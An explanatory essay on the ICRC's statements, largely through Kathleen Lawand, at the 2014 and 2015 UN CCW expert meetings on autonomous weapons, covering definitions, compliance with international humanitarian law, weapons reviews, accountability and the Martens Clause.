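# Kathleen Lawand and the ICRC at the 2014 and 2015 UN Meetings on Autonomous Weapons

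## The two meetings, the ICRC's speakers and the weapons they meant

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets without human intervention. The first two multilateral meetings on such weapons took place in Geneva in May 2014 and April 2015. Governments met to discuss the weapons, and nobody at either meeting had authority to negotiate a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took part in both meetings, and Kathleen Lawand, the head of its Arms Unit, gave its opening statement each time.

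The two meetings were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Protocol IV outlawed blinding lasers in 1995, before they became operational, and speakers in 2014 often cited it as a precedent. The ICRC's *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a statement to that year's annual meeting, counted 121 member states and described the treaty's aim as protecting civilians from indiscriminate weapons and sparing combatants injuries that serve no military purpose. The CCW is thus part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, which limit how armed conflict may be fought and protect people who take no part in it.

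The ICRC was founded in 1863, and the Geneva Conventions grew out of its work. It assists victims of armed conflict and, under a mandate from states, promotes and develops IHL. Its Arms Unit is part of its Legal Division. The participant list in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) identifies Lawand as head of the unit and Neil Davison as its science adviser.

### From the 2013 mandate to the two meetings

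On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, and several, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked for the CCW to take up the matter. It did so on 15 November 2013. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection would have blocked the proposal (Wareham 2014, *Report on Activities*).

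The mandate called only for a four-day informal Meeting of Experts on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair would report on the discussion under his own responsibility, so delegations did not have to agree on a text. A year later, states renewed the mandate in the same terms for a meeting of up to five days, according to the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

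Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance; Wareham gives the number of states as 87 in one place and 86 in another. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the second, from 13 to 17 April 2015. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015) puts attendance at 90 countries. Both meetings began with a general exchange of views, followed by thematic sessions in which invited experts spoke first and delegations responded.

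### The ICRC's own meeting and its highlights

From 26 to 28 March 2014, before the first of these meetings, the ICRC held its own at the Château de Penthes in Geneva, with government experts from 21 states and 13 independent experts. The states included China, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The independent experts included the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, who disagree about whether anyone should build autonomous weapons, as well as Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Heyns. Lawand chaired the session on existing and new weapons and the one on ethics.

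Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The summary the ICRC (2014) published on 9 May therefore attributes remarks to "the speaker" or "a participant". The ICRC took sole responsibility for the summary. The full report followed in November, with an agenda, a list of names and a background paper the ICRC had circulated beforehand. The ICRC noted that this paper did not necessarily represent its institutional positions.

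That caution applies even more to Lawand's speech of 13 May, published as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014). In the first half she relayed highlights of the March discussion and warned that they did not represent a convergence of the participants' views. In the second she asked six questions on the ICRC's behalf: which weapons the discussion should cover, what "meaningful human control" is, what existing weapons can teach, what growing autonomy means for compliance with IHL, whether such weapons are necessary, and whether they are ethically acceptable.

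The highlights in the first half of the speech are easy to misquote as the ICRC's own views, which come in the second. In the highlights, Lawand attributes to "some" the argument that human dignity requires a human to take the decision to kill. She also includes the views that existing law is sufficient and that only an explicit ban will do, which the ICRC could hardly have held together. On other points the two halves are closer. The highlights include strong doubt that software could make the judgements IHL requires, and Lawand expressed a similar doubt herself in an ICRC news release the day before the speech, calling the task a "monumental programming challenge" that might prove impossible.

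### Who spoke, and what record remains

The ICRC spoke on substance at least eight times across the two meetings. Its website has the full text of both of Lawand's opening statements, the second as *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015). The main sources for most of the other remarks are two reports by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) gives the order of speakers in 2015. One further remark from 2014 appears in a yearbook chapter by Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*.

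| Date | Occasion | Speaker | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2014 | Opening session | Kathleen Lawand | Full text from the ICRC |
| 14 May 2014 | Technical session | ICRC delegation | Notes by Wareham; one point in Boulanin and Grip |
| 14 May 2014 | Legal session | ICRC delegation | Notes by Wareham |
| 15 May 2014 | Operational session | ICRC delegation | Notes by Wareham |
| 13 April 2015 | Opening session | Kathleen Lawand | Full text from the ICRC |
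| 14 April 2015 | Panel on characteristics | Neil Davison | Speaking points on the UN's website |
| 15 April 2015 | Panel on IHL | Kathleen Lawand | Notes by Wareham |
| 17 April 2015 | Closing session | ICRC delegation | Text on the UN's website; one point in Wareham |

Wareham was a campaigner, and the ICRC did not share her coalition's demand for a ban. Her notes closely match the wording of the ICRC's published texts where the two overlap, so her direct quotations seem safe to use. Her paraphrases need more care. She links to no text of Lawand's panel remarks of 15 April 2015, though she links to one for each of the other two panellists. Her summary of Lawand's remarks mentions a risk that "could require outright prohibition of a specific weapon system", but the clause is too compressed to show what Lawand meant. She gives the subject of Davison's panel, which included autonomy in the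 "critical functions", but not his argument.

The ICRC is also easily confused with ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the campaign and whose members spoke in many of the same sessions. In the technical session of 14 May 2014, ICRAC warned that compliance with IHL could not be guaranteed for the foreseeable future. The ICRC spoke shortly afterwards and made a different point. Lawand once addressed ICRAC's annual meeting, in April 2016, but as an invited guest. According to the ICRC's article on the event, *Autonomous weapons systems*, she told her hosts that the ICRC was not calling for a ban.

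### Weapons defined by their critical functions

That morning the ICRC discussed how to define the weapons. At the March meeting, its working definition had been weapons that can independently select and attack targets, meaning that they have autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. Lawand refined this definition in April 2015, so that "select" covered searching for or detecting a target, identifying it and tracking it, and "attack" covered intercepting, using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. Under this definition, a weapon that can do both without human intervention is an autonomous weapon system.

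The definition concerns only targeting. An armed drone may take off, navigate and land by itself, but it falls outside the definition if an operator picks the target and fires by remote control. In its background paper, the ICRC placed the armed drones of the day in this category, as far as anyone outside the armed forces could tell. The test is whether a weapon, once switched on, searches for and identifies targets itself, and whether it then attacks without a person's approval.

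A weapon doesn't have to be clever, learn, adapt or be aimed at people to meet this definition. It can also have a human supervisor. Lawand observed in 2015 that an operator oversees most existing autonomous weapon systems in real time, and she still called them autonomous.

Quite a few weapons already in service therefore qualify as autonomous weapons. The background paper lists ship and land defences against missiles, rockets and aircraft, among them Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome. Phalanx is a 20 mm naval gun that detects, tracks and fires at incoming threats by itself. Another group is loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. The Israeli Harpy carries a warhead and searches for radar emissions before attacking.

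The third group, sentry guns, comes closest to the case that troubled people most, because these weapons can target humans. Samsung's SGR-A1 combines a machine gun with a grenade launcher and apparently has two modes. In the first, it identifies a target and a remote operator must authorise the attack. In the second, it attacks by itself. On a strict reading, the gun meets the definition only in the second mode. The ICRC hedged its account of the sentry guns, which relied partly on manufacturers' claims, and warned that there was little public information on how much autonomy any of these weapons used.

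Homing munitions are harder to classify. Some missiles fly to a programmed location and only then use radar to determine what to strike. One speaker in March followed a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which separates weapons that select their own targets from "semi-autonomous" ones that engage only targets or target groups a human has selected. Under that definition, a munition sent to look for tanks in a given area is semi-autonomous. The ICRC's background paper instead counts such munitions among weapons with a level of autonomy in target selection and attack. It excludes munitions guided by laser or GPS to one pre-selected target, but adds in a footnote that even this distinction may not be valid, since a heat-seeking weapon has a crude ability to choose its target. Lawand did not settle the question in either opening statement.

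### Why not "automated" versus "autonomous"?

Many delegations wanted a different dividing line, which one speaker in March had drawn in technical terms. An automatic system follows fixed rules, so the same input gives the same action, while an autonomous system uses probabilities to determine whether, when and how to act, so its behaviour is less certain. The same speaker expected future military systems to be hybrids of the two, which makes the distinction less useful for classifying weapons.

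The ICRC told the technical session that "there is no clear line between automated and autonomous weapon systems" and suggested looking at the critical functions instead. Sweden described automation and autonomy as a continuum, and the United States also doubted that clear dividing lines existed. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise urged delegations to concentrate on functions such as target selection.

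Lawand added a legal reason in 2015. Selecting and attacking targets are the functions that matter most to targeting decisions, and the IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern targeting. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, since a blurry line between automated and autonomous weapons could still be useful. But that line sorts weapons by their software, while the law deals with whom they hit and who chose the target. A purely rule-based gun that fires at the wrong boat raises the same legal question as one that learns.

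The ICRC also disputed the word "lethal" in the meetings' title. France found the word useful for distinguishing attacks on people from attacks on objects. The ICRC answered, in a statement that Boulanin and Grip summarise, that lethality is not inherent in a weapon because it also depends on how someone uses the weapon and how vulnerable the victim is. So-called non-lethal weapons, for example, have killed people.

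### Existing weapons or future ones?

In 2014 most delegations understood autonomous weapons to be weapons that nobody had yet built. France called a definition premature but excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems. In France's view, an autonomous weapon would operate without human supervision, act unpredictably and adapt to changing surroundings, which pointed to self-learning artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom said in 2015 that lethal autonomous weapons systems "do not exist and may never exist".

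This view has some merit. Navies had used automatic close-in defences for years, and much of what worried people (learning, unpredictability, nobody watching) did not apply to them. A definition that includes Phalanx can also make any talk of restrictions look like a threat to equipment that protects ships' crews. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, raised a related objection in the 2014 legal session, warning that requiring meaningful human control could call many existing systems into doubt.

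The ICRC answered that the definition set the scope of discussion and did not determine which weapons were unlawful. In the operational session of May 2014, it asked whether delegates risked missing the point by dwelling on science fiction. It proposed discussing "science fact" instead, since limited autonomy was already spreading gradually to more robotic weapons. In 2015, Lawand similarly warned that debating only distant scenarios risked neglecting weapons in use or close to deployment. Existing systems mostly ran autonomously for short periods, on narrow tasks, against limited types of target. Future ones might operate with fewer limits on time and place and more freedom to determine their targets. Studying the present limits, and the legal reviews behind them, could help states judge how much autonomy was acceptable and in what circumstances.

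Lawand and the UK described similar machines but differed over what to call them. In the same 2015 intervention, the UK acknowledged that a limited number of defensive systems could operate in an automatic mode, with a person always setting the parameters, which is close to Lawand's account of existing autonomous weapons. The name determined whether those machines were up for discussion, because under the British usage a country could oppose autonomous weapons without examining any weapon it already owned.

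The ICRC's approach gained some acceptance. Simon-Michel's report on the first meeting lists, among the key elements of autonomy, the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention, which is very nearly the critical-functions test. It also records that most delegations thought it too early to agree on any definition.

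## Can such a weapon obey the laws of war, and who answers if it does not?

Only a few delegations at either meeting questioned whether IHL applies to autonomous weapons. According to Wareham's notes, Pakistan said in 2014 that it was "highly debatable" to apply existing law to a "killing machine", and China warned in 2015 that states could not take the automatic application of IHL for granted. Much more of the debate was about whether a machine could comply with IHL, particularly the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

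Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Forces also may not attack a fighter who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through wounds or surrender. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite advantage at the time. A bridge can therefore gain or lose this status during a conflict.

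The rule of proportionality allows some harm to civilians, but not harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, to keep incidental harm low, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be indiscriminate or disproportionate.

In its summary of the March 2014 meeting, the ICRC stressed that all three rules typically call for qualitative judgement. According to Wareham, Sharkey told delegates in May 2014 that there is no quantitative way to balance military advantage against civilian deaths.

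### A ship's gun and a sentry gun

How much judgement a weapon needs depends on where it is. For an automatic gun that defends a warship in open water against missiles, distinction is fairly easy, because an incoming missile is a military object and can be recognised by its speed and heading. The main danger is that the radar mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Distinction is harder for a sentry gun at a junction in a contested town. The sensors of 2014 could detect heat, a uniform, a weapon or incoming fire. But a civilian may carry a rifle, and a soldier in full uniform who is slumped against a wall or has both hands raised is no longer a lawful target. Distinction can depend on what a person intends, as Bonnie Docherty argued in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014).

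Proportionality is also easier to judge for the ship's gun than for the gun in the town. Far out at sea there may be no civilians nearby, and the advantage of saving the ship hardly changes from one missile to the next, so officers can weigh civilian harm against that advantage before they switch the gun on. In the town, the value of shooting one gunman depends on what he is guarding and what the rest of both armies are doing, none of which the gun can detect. One speaker in March 2014 concluded that either a person must stay in constant contact with the weapon to supply that wider picture, or someone must find a way to keep its database up to date.

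To take the required precautions, the sentry gun would also have to detect that a child has run into the street, or that the gunman has dropped his weapon, and hold its fire. The ship's gun has less to detect, and a sailor can usually switch it off. But a participant in March asked how meaningful such supervision is when the time to intervene is extremely short.

The ship's gun, then, complies because people make the legal judgements beforehand and the empty sea keeps their assumptions true. Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, explains in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) how this arrangement fails. Users have less control over a weapon's effects if it runs for longer, covers a wider area, identifies targets by broader indicators, or operates among more people and objects that match those indicators.

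### From autonomy to unpredictability to unlawfulness

Lawand's main legal argument in May 2014 was about predictability. She argued that weapons with more freedom to determine their own operations may become less predictable. She asked how anyone could adequately test a weapon and verify that it does its intended job if nobody can predict its likely effects. She also asked how a state could lawfully develop or deploy a weapon without a guarantee that it will comply with IHL.

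Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. In these legal reviews, reviewers judge a weapon by its intended use and by the effects its design produces, so they need test results. The ICRC noted in its summary that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous systems. Testing a weapon that adapts to its surroundings is harder than testing a rifle's accuracy, because the important failures may occur in situations that nobody thought to test.

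One speaker in March held that a weapon is unlawful unless its users can guarantee compliance in all circumstances. That standard seems too strict, since no weapon meets it. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, called predictability imperative in the 2014 legal session but added that every weapon can malfunction. At a later side event, covered in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), a speaker named Hagström said that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons and emphasized extensive testing and competent operators. A more modest version of Lawand's argument still holds. Commanders need to know roughly how often a weapon fails and under what conditions, and greater autonomy makes both harder to establish.

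### From "not possible" to "serious doubts"

The ICRC's wording changed between the two meetings. In 2014 Lawand reported, as a highlight of the March discussion, that programming a machine to make the judgements behind the three rules was "not possible with current technology" and unlikely to become possible in the foreseeable future. In 2015, speaking for the ICRC itself, she said there were "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could comply "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

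The 2014 sentence is about whether software can make legal judgements, while the 2015 sentence is about whether a weapon can comply with the law, so "serious doubts" is not a retreat. The ship's gun can comply without judging anything. The 2015 wording allows for such weapons and expresses the ICRC's doubts about the rest. Lawand also concluded from it, as she had not in 2014, that it seemed evident that overall human control over selecting targets and using force against them would continue to be required.

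### Could remote control do the same job?

Even a weapon that can comply with the laws of war may be unnecessary. Lawand's fifth question in 2014 was whether forces could accomplish the same military tasks while people kept direct control of selecting and attacking targets, for instance by remote operation. If so, the ICRC said, autonomy in those functions may not be needed, "at least not in most circumstances". British speakers had already said in March that their country was committed, as a matter of policy, to remotely piloted systems over highly automated ones, as an absolute guarantee of oversight.

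The qualification "in most circumstances" matters. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the 2014 meeting that militaries had two main reasons to take people out of the loop: speed and the loss of communications. A remote operator can do the sentry gun's job. An operator may be too slow against a fast missile, but that is also the case in which the law is easiest to satisfy. When an armed drone loses its link over a town, the military case for autonomy is fairly strong, but the legal doubts are greatest. Scharre asked whether such a drone should return home, strike fixed targets or switch to surveillance, and whether it could defend itself.

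### The case that machines might comply better

Several speakers thought the ICRC's comparison left out the record of human soldiers. Sassòli granted that computers could not yet tell civilians from combatants but assumed that one day they would. He argued that they would process information faster than people and would not commit rape, and that only human beings can be inhumane. Waxman said that autonomous weapons might reduce the danger to civilians by removing mistakes and emotions, and he rejected the idea that compliance with IHL inherently requires human judgement. At the March meeting, two speakers had said that a machine that did not need to protect itself could take extra precautions before firing, and that its recordings would make attacks easier to investigate.

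Israel made the most practical argument that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war. Its delegation called it "unfounded" to say that they could never reach certain capabilities and wanted states to assess each system case by case. It said people could simplify a weapon's environment by limiting it to a particular territory, set of targets or task, and could program it to hold fire and wait for a human when the situation was unclear. It also argued that such weapons might comply better than people because they would be more predictable and unemotional. Israel raised this again in 2015 and, by Wareham's account, was the only delegation in that year's opening debate to suggest that the weapons might have benefits.

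The ICRC replied from the floor in 2014 that the legal panel had relied on "many assumptions and unknowns". It also asked whether the speakers, who had claimed that autonomous weapons are probably not inherently illegal, meant that they were lawful in some circumstances or in all. A weapon that is lawful in some circumstances may still be unlawful in most of the places where an army would like to use it. Several participants in March had answered the argument about emotions by pointing out that a remotely operated weapon offers many of the same advantages. Heather Roff of ICRAC objected that rape in war is often state policy, so removing soldiers' passions would not eliminate it.

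Israel and the ICRC directly contradicted each other on predictability, though they seem to have had different weapons in mind. A weapon confined to one stretch of water and one class of target may well be more predictable than a frightened conscript, but one that adapts to its surroundings may not be. Israel's limits on place, target and task are also close to the narrow scenarios that Lawand exempted a year later. The remaining dispute is whether armed forces would keep to those limits. Participants in March warned of "mission creep", in which a force uses a weapon designed for one limited context in wider ones, and thought restrictions would be especially hard to enforce on non-state armed groups.

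There was also no agreed standard for judging these weapons. Sassòli compared them with existing human soldiers. Several people at the March meeting wanted to hold machines to a higher standard, partly because the public would tolerate war crimes by machines even less than those by soldiers. Data about error rates would not settle that disagreement, since a machine could perform better than a soldier and still not meet the higher standard.

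### Are national reviews enough?

On the afternoon of 15 April 2015, Lawand sat on the IHL panel with two other lawyers, William Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University. Both men argued that current law could handle autonomous weapons, rejected a ban or moratorium, and recommended concentrating on Article 36 reviews. Britain also saw "no reason to believe" that IHL could not cope with an evolution in automation.

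One attraction of this position is that the duty to review already binds the parties to Additional Protocol I, and some states outside the protocol carry out reviews too. Another is that a review covers one actual weapon, which suits technology that varies as much as this does. Switzerland drew from this position the firm rule that states should test an autonomous weapon adequately and should not field it if it does not act predictably and in compliance with IHL.

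Lawand also supported reviews. The ICRC publishes a guide to them. That Monday she had offered the ICRC's advice to states without a review procedure and asked states with one to share their reviews of existing autonomous weapons. But on the panel she said the weapons raised too many issues to leave solely to national reviews, and she warned of inconsistent application of IHL. In its closing statement two days later, the ICRC likewise treated reviews as no substitute for work on international limits.

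Two states could examine the same sentry gun and disagree about how many mistaken shots are acceptable, and neither would have to tell the other. Brazil asked the panel whether countries would develop different benchmarks, even within the same army. India pointed out that weapons often acquire autonomy gradually, through changes to existing systems. It is then unclear when an upgraded gun becomes a new weapon that needs a review. China asked why states had needed the CCW or the Chemical Weapons Convention at all if Article 36 was enough.

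Article 36 agreed with the ICRC and criticised existing practice more bluntly, saying that few states complied, transparency was lacking, nobody had standardised the process, and it was unclear how to assess the human control a lawful weapon needs. It also asked what guidance a review should give to soldiers. Reviewers ordinarily consider a weapon's normal, intended use and leave the legality of each attack to the people carrying it out. That division is harder to maintain with an autonomous weapon, because the machine takes over part of the targeting. A review that approves the weapon only for defensive use on open ground achieves little unless the unit that switches it on knows of the restriction.

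To improve weapon reviews, the United States suggested drawing up best practices, Germany wanted the CCW to provide a framework for publishing national procedures, and the Netherlands favoured peer review. These proposals would address the secrecy and some of the inconsistency, but each state would still judge its own weapons. In March 2019 the ICRC still called effective reviews critical, while asking whether states needed to clarify the law or write new rules. On a panel at the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's international conference, Conroy (2024) ranked strengthening existing mechanisms, including reviews, as the easiest available measure.

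### How the 2014 forecast has aged

The forecast that software was unlikely to make these judgements "in the foreseeable future" gave no date, so it cannot be proved wrong in any particular year. It also treated two abilities as one, though they have to be assessed separately. Target recognition means identifying a tank, a rifle or a pair of raised hands. Legal judgement means deciding whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities, or whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive.

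The ICRC summary's account of machine recognition in 2014 is out of date. It described visual recognition as unreliable and automatic target recognition as usable only in simple, uncluttered scenes, but machine learning has since greatly improved image recognition. The summary also described robotic systems as incapable of complex reasoning, which is no longer true of the best AI systems of late 2026.

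It doesn't follow that a weapon can now apply the law. Engineers can test recognition against known answers, but they have none for whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and experienced commanders may disagree about it. An AI system might also reason well about proportionality from a complete written file, yet fail in a weapon with a few sensors, a few seconds to decide and an enemy trying to deceive it. The forecast about legal judgement remains unresolved, and it seems too early to be confident either way.

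The predictability argument has held up better than the 2014 forecast about ability. *Towards limits on autonomous weapons*, a later ICRC statement to a CCW meeting, names machine-learning algorithms as an example of technology that may bring "inherent unpredictability" into weapons. The methods that weakened that forecast may therefore have made weapons harder to test.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

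Lawand did not raise accountability in either opening statement. The argument about accountability appears in the summary that the ICRC made available to delegates in May 2014, which attributes it to the speakers and participants at the March meeting. They discussed four legal routes to it.

Many speakers favoured state responsibility, under which a country answers for violations of IHL by its forces. One would also have held a state responsible if its inadequate review let through a weapon that better testing would have stopped. State responsibility doesn't require finding a guilty individual, but it also leaves individuals unpunished. The other routes are individual criminal liability for war crimes, manufacturers' liability (for example, for negligence or breach of contract), and corporate criminal liability, which exists only where domestic law accepts that a company can commit a crime.

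The "accountability gap" concerns criminal liability, because a war-crimes conviction requires knowledge or intent. Suppose the sentry gun in the town kills a fighter who is surrendering. The commander who switched it on did not mean to kill anyone who had surrendered and may have had no reason to expect it. The programmer wrote the recognition software years earlier, in peacetime, without knowing where it would be used. Both contributed to the death, but it may be that neither had the knowledge or intent the crime requires. A less predictable weapon makes it harder to show that anyone knew what it would do.

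A participant in March suggested that a programmer who intentionally built a weapon to commit war crimes could be liable, even for work done in peacetime, if the weapon later carried them out in an armed conflict. Proving liability would still be very hard, because many people contribute to a complex weapon and prosecutors would have to identify the one responsible.

Thilo Marauhn, a law professor at the University of Giessen, thought the difficulty was overstated. He told the May 2014 meeting that responsibility was mainly a question of command and control, not a technical one. According to Wareham's report of his talk, the decisive moment is "the launching of the attack", and the law would still apply to the programmer, the commander and a civilian supervisor. ICRAC answered that this treats the launch as the final human decision when people are in fact handing decision-making over to the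 machine.

Marauhn's reply identifies whom to investigate, but it does not by itself show that this person knew what the weapon would do. That hardly matters for the ship's gun, because the person who activates it knows what it will fire at. For the sentry gun, much depends on what the commander knew about its faults. Someone who sends a weapon into a crowded street knowing that it cannot recognise surrender is much easier to blame than someone who relied on misleading test results.

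The accountability gap is not entirely new. Australia asked about command responsibility when an existing guided weapon behaves unexpectedly and misses its target. Accidents with ordinary weapons can also kill civilians without anyone having committed a war crime. Autonomy could make such cases more common, and it could let a commander plead ignorance of a machine that nobody fully understood. This objection is narrower and more convincing than the claim that no one would ever answer for the weapon's attacks.

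States discussed accountability again during Lawand's 2015 panel. Norway warned of serious consequences if an accountability gap emerged, Britain set out its chain of accountability and command responsibility, and France said that IHL needs "criminal law behind it" to apply. Wareham's summary of Lawand's talk contains nothing on accountability. At a CCW session four years later, participants maintained that responsibility for using a weapon exists however autonomous the weapon is, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019).

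## Public conscience and the Martens Clause

In the legal session of April 2015, Greece asked delegates what the legal basis for prohibiting autonomous weapons would be if they could fully comply with IHL. Greece was not comfortable with leaving life and death decisions to machines, but according to Wareham's report it could think of only one legal principle that might apply, the Martens Clause. Under this clause, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no specific rule covers a case.

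### From the Hague to the CCW

The clause takes its name from Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) recounts that delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted them to be liable to execution, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. Martens read out a declaration to get past the dispute, and the conference put it in the preamble to Hague Convention II. Under it, until states had a more complete code, everyone would be protected by the principles of international law that came from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

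States have kept versions of the clause ever since, including in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The 1973 draft of Additional Protocol I had it in the preamble, but negotiators moved it into Article 1, among the binding provisions. In the CCW it is in the preamble. A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties by itself.

### A reminder, a guide or a rule?

Lawyers have never agreed on what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that customary law, the rules that come from what states do and accept as binding, still applies after states sign a treaty. A weapon can therefore be unlawful even if no treaty bans it, but anyone who calls it unlawful must point to a customary rule. Britain argued this about nuclear weapons in the 1990s. For autonomous weapons, this reading adds little to the targeting rules, since no customary rule banned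 such weapons in 2014 and navies had used automatic guns for years.

Lawyers can also use the clause to interpret vague rules. For example, a lawyer might cite the principles of humanity to argue that the duty to call off an unlawful attack includes keeping a person able to stop the weapon.

On the widest reading of the Martens Clause, humanity and public conscience are themselves grounds for finding a weapon unlawful, even if it breaks no treaty or customary rule. Only this reading would give Greece the legal basis it was looking for.

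In its July 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology" and treated it as customary law, but did not explain how it works. Judge Shahabuddeen, who dissented, argued for the widest reading. He reasoned that if the clause is a rule, it must require something of states, which a mere reminder of other rules does not. He also noted that Belgium's delegate in 1899 had opposed some draft provisions and felt able to vote for them only after the conference adopted Martens's declaration. He inferred that the delegate thought the declaration gave protection that the provisions lacked. Professor Greenwood, whom Ticehurst cites for the opposing view, thought public conscience too vague to support a separate rule of law.

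Much of this dispute is about who makes the law. In the nuclear case, the United States argued that no customary rule could form over the objection of the nuclear states, whose interests it would most affect. By the same logic, the countries that build autonomous weapons could prevent a customary rule against them. Ticehurst favoured a wider reading of the Martens Clause because it gives smaller states a say. That reading also makes the law less certain, since the public conscience, unlike a treaty, has no text for a commander to consult.

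### What the ICRC asked

In May 2014 Lawand said that "perhaps the fundamental question" was whether autonomous weapons are compatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. She added that there was "a sense of deep discomfort" with any weapon that places the use of force beyond human control. The ICRC's text does not specify who felt this discomfort or what legal consequences it should have.

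The ICRC returned to the clause the next day, after two of the three lawyers on the legal panel had played it down. According to Wareham, its delegation recalled the Court's 1996 remark about new technology and described the clause as customary international law. This countered the view that the clause is mere rhetoric, but it did not commit the ICRC to the widest reading, because the Court had not adopted that reading.

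In April 2015 Lawand asked delegations whether they thought it morally acceptable, "and if so under what circumstances", for a machine to decide who lives and who dies in battle without human intervention. She asked about morality, not legality, and allowed that the answer might be yes in some circumstances. In the same speech the ICRC said it was not then calling for a ban or a moratorium. It would hardly have put the matter this way if it had believed that the Martens Clause already outlawed these weapons.

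She also said that autonomy in selecting and attacking targets raises ethical questions "notably when force is used autonomously against human targets". Her emphasis on human targets helps clarify the discomfort, because an autonomous naval gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches does not aim at people and is not obviously beyond human control.

### The dignity argument

At the ICRC's expert meeting of March 2014, some participants argued that how people die matters even when they are lawful targets, and that respect for human dignity means leaving the decision to kill with a human. This is the ethical argument that depends least on technology. The ICRC reported it but did not adopt it.

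Suppose a sentry gun in a contested town shoots an enemy fighter who is a lawful target, and harms nobody else. A soldier at the same spot would have fired the same shot. On the dignity view, the machine's shot is still worse, because nobody considered the man's life before ending it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and member of ICRAC, told the May 2014 meeting that a machine cannot consider the value of a human life, and that the laws of war rest on recognising the humanity of those about to die. A soldier may also spare someone whom the law permits him to kill.

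The dignity argument doesn't depend on the gun making mistakes, so better sensors would not resolve it. It is open to other objections, however. The U.S. Delegation (2015) replied that any discussion of dignity must take account of the violence to dignity in all armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Artillery crews do not consider each man in the trench they shell. A defender of the dignity view could answer that the crew at least chose to attack that trench at that moment. But the officer who switches on a sentry gun also chooses a place, a period and a type of target. The disagreement is then about how specific a human decision has to be, which is harder to settle than whether a human made a decision at all.

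In 2015 Canada raised what seems the harder objection when it asked about the dignity of those whose lives autonomous weapons could save. If a machine killed fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, requiring a human decision would mean more civilian deaths, and the dignity argument gives no way to decide how many would be too many. Remote control might save the same people and leave the decision with a person, but only where it is practical. The dignity argument is therefore fairly strong against a machine that finds and attacks people when an operator could do so instead, but weak against one that shoots down missiles.

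### Does the clause prohibit anything?

Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the 2014 meeting that the Martens Clause is not a binding rule, but that public conscience is a valid ethical consideration. Waxman said that the clause imposes no additional requirements, and that the opposite interpretation does not reflect the view of many states. The United States denied that the clause prohibits any weapon. It argued that if public opinion could make a weapon unlawful, the content of IHL would change whenever public opinion did, and that people often denounce new weapons.

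A year later the U.S. Delegation still rejected a categorical prohibition but conceded more, calling the clause "germane to the issue of autonomy" and accepting that humanity and public conscience might point to emerging norms. It wanted delegates to separate what is legally prohibited from what is morally undesirable. It also explained that, without higher-level approval, American policy allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks but not to select humans as targets. The United States thus already followed, as policy, a limit close to the one that concerned the ICRC, but denied that the law required it.

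Heyns took the opposite view of the clause in 2014, calling autonomous weapons the "exact kind of situation that the Martens Clause is designed to address". India thought the clause an important reference point but doubted that it would be an adequate filter for new weapons. It also warned that public conscience might not have an effect in time to prevent casualties.

Russia's support in 2015 was more surprising. Russia called the clause "an integral part of customary international law" and "a very significant barrier", apparently meaning a barrier to developing these weapons. In the nuclear case it had argued that the clause was redundant because states had completed their code of the laws of war in 1949 and 1977. The 2015 position helps those who want the clause taken seriously, but the change also suggests that a state's reading of the clause may depend on the weapon.

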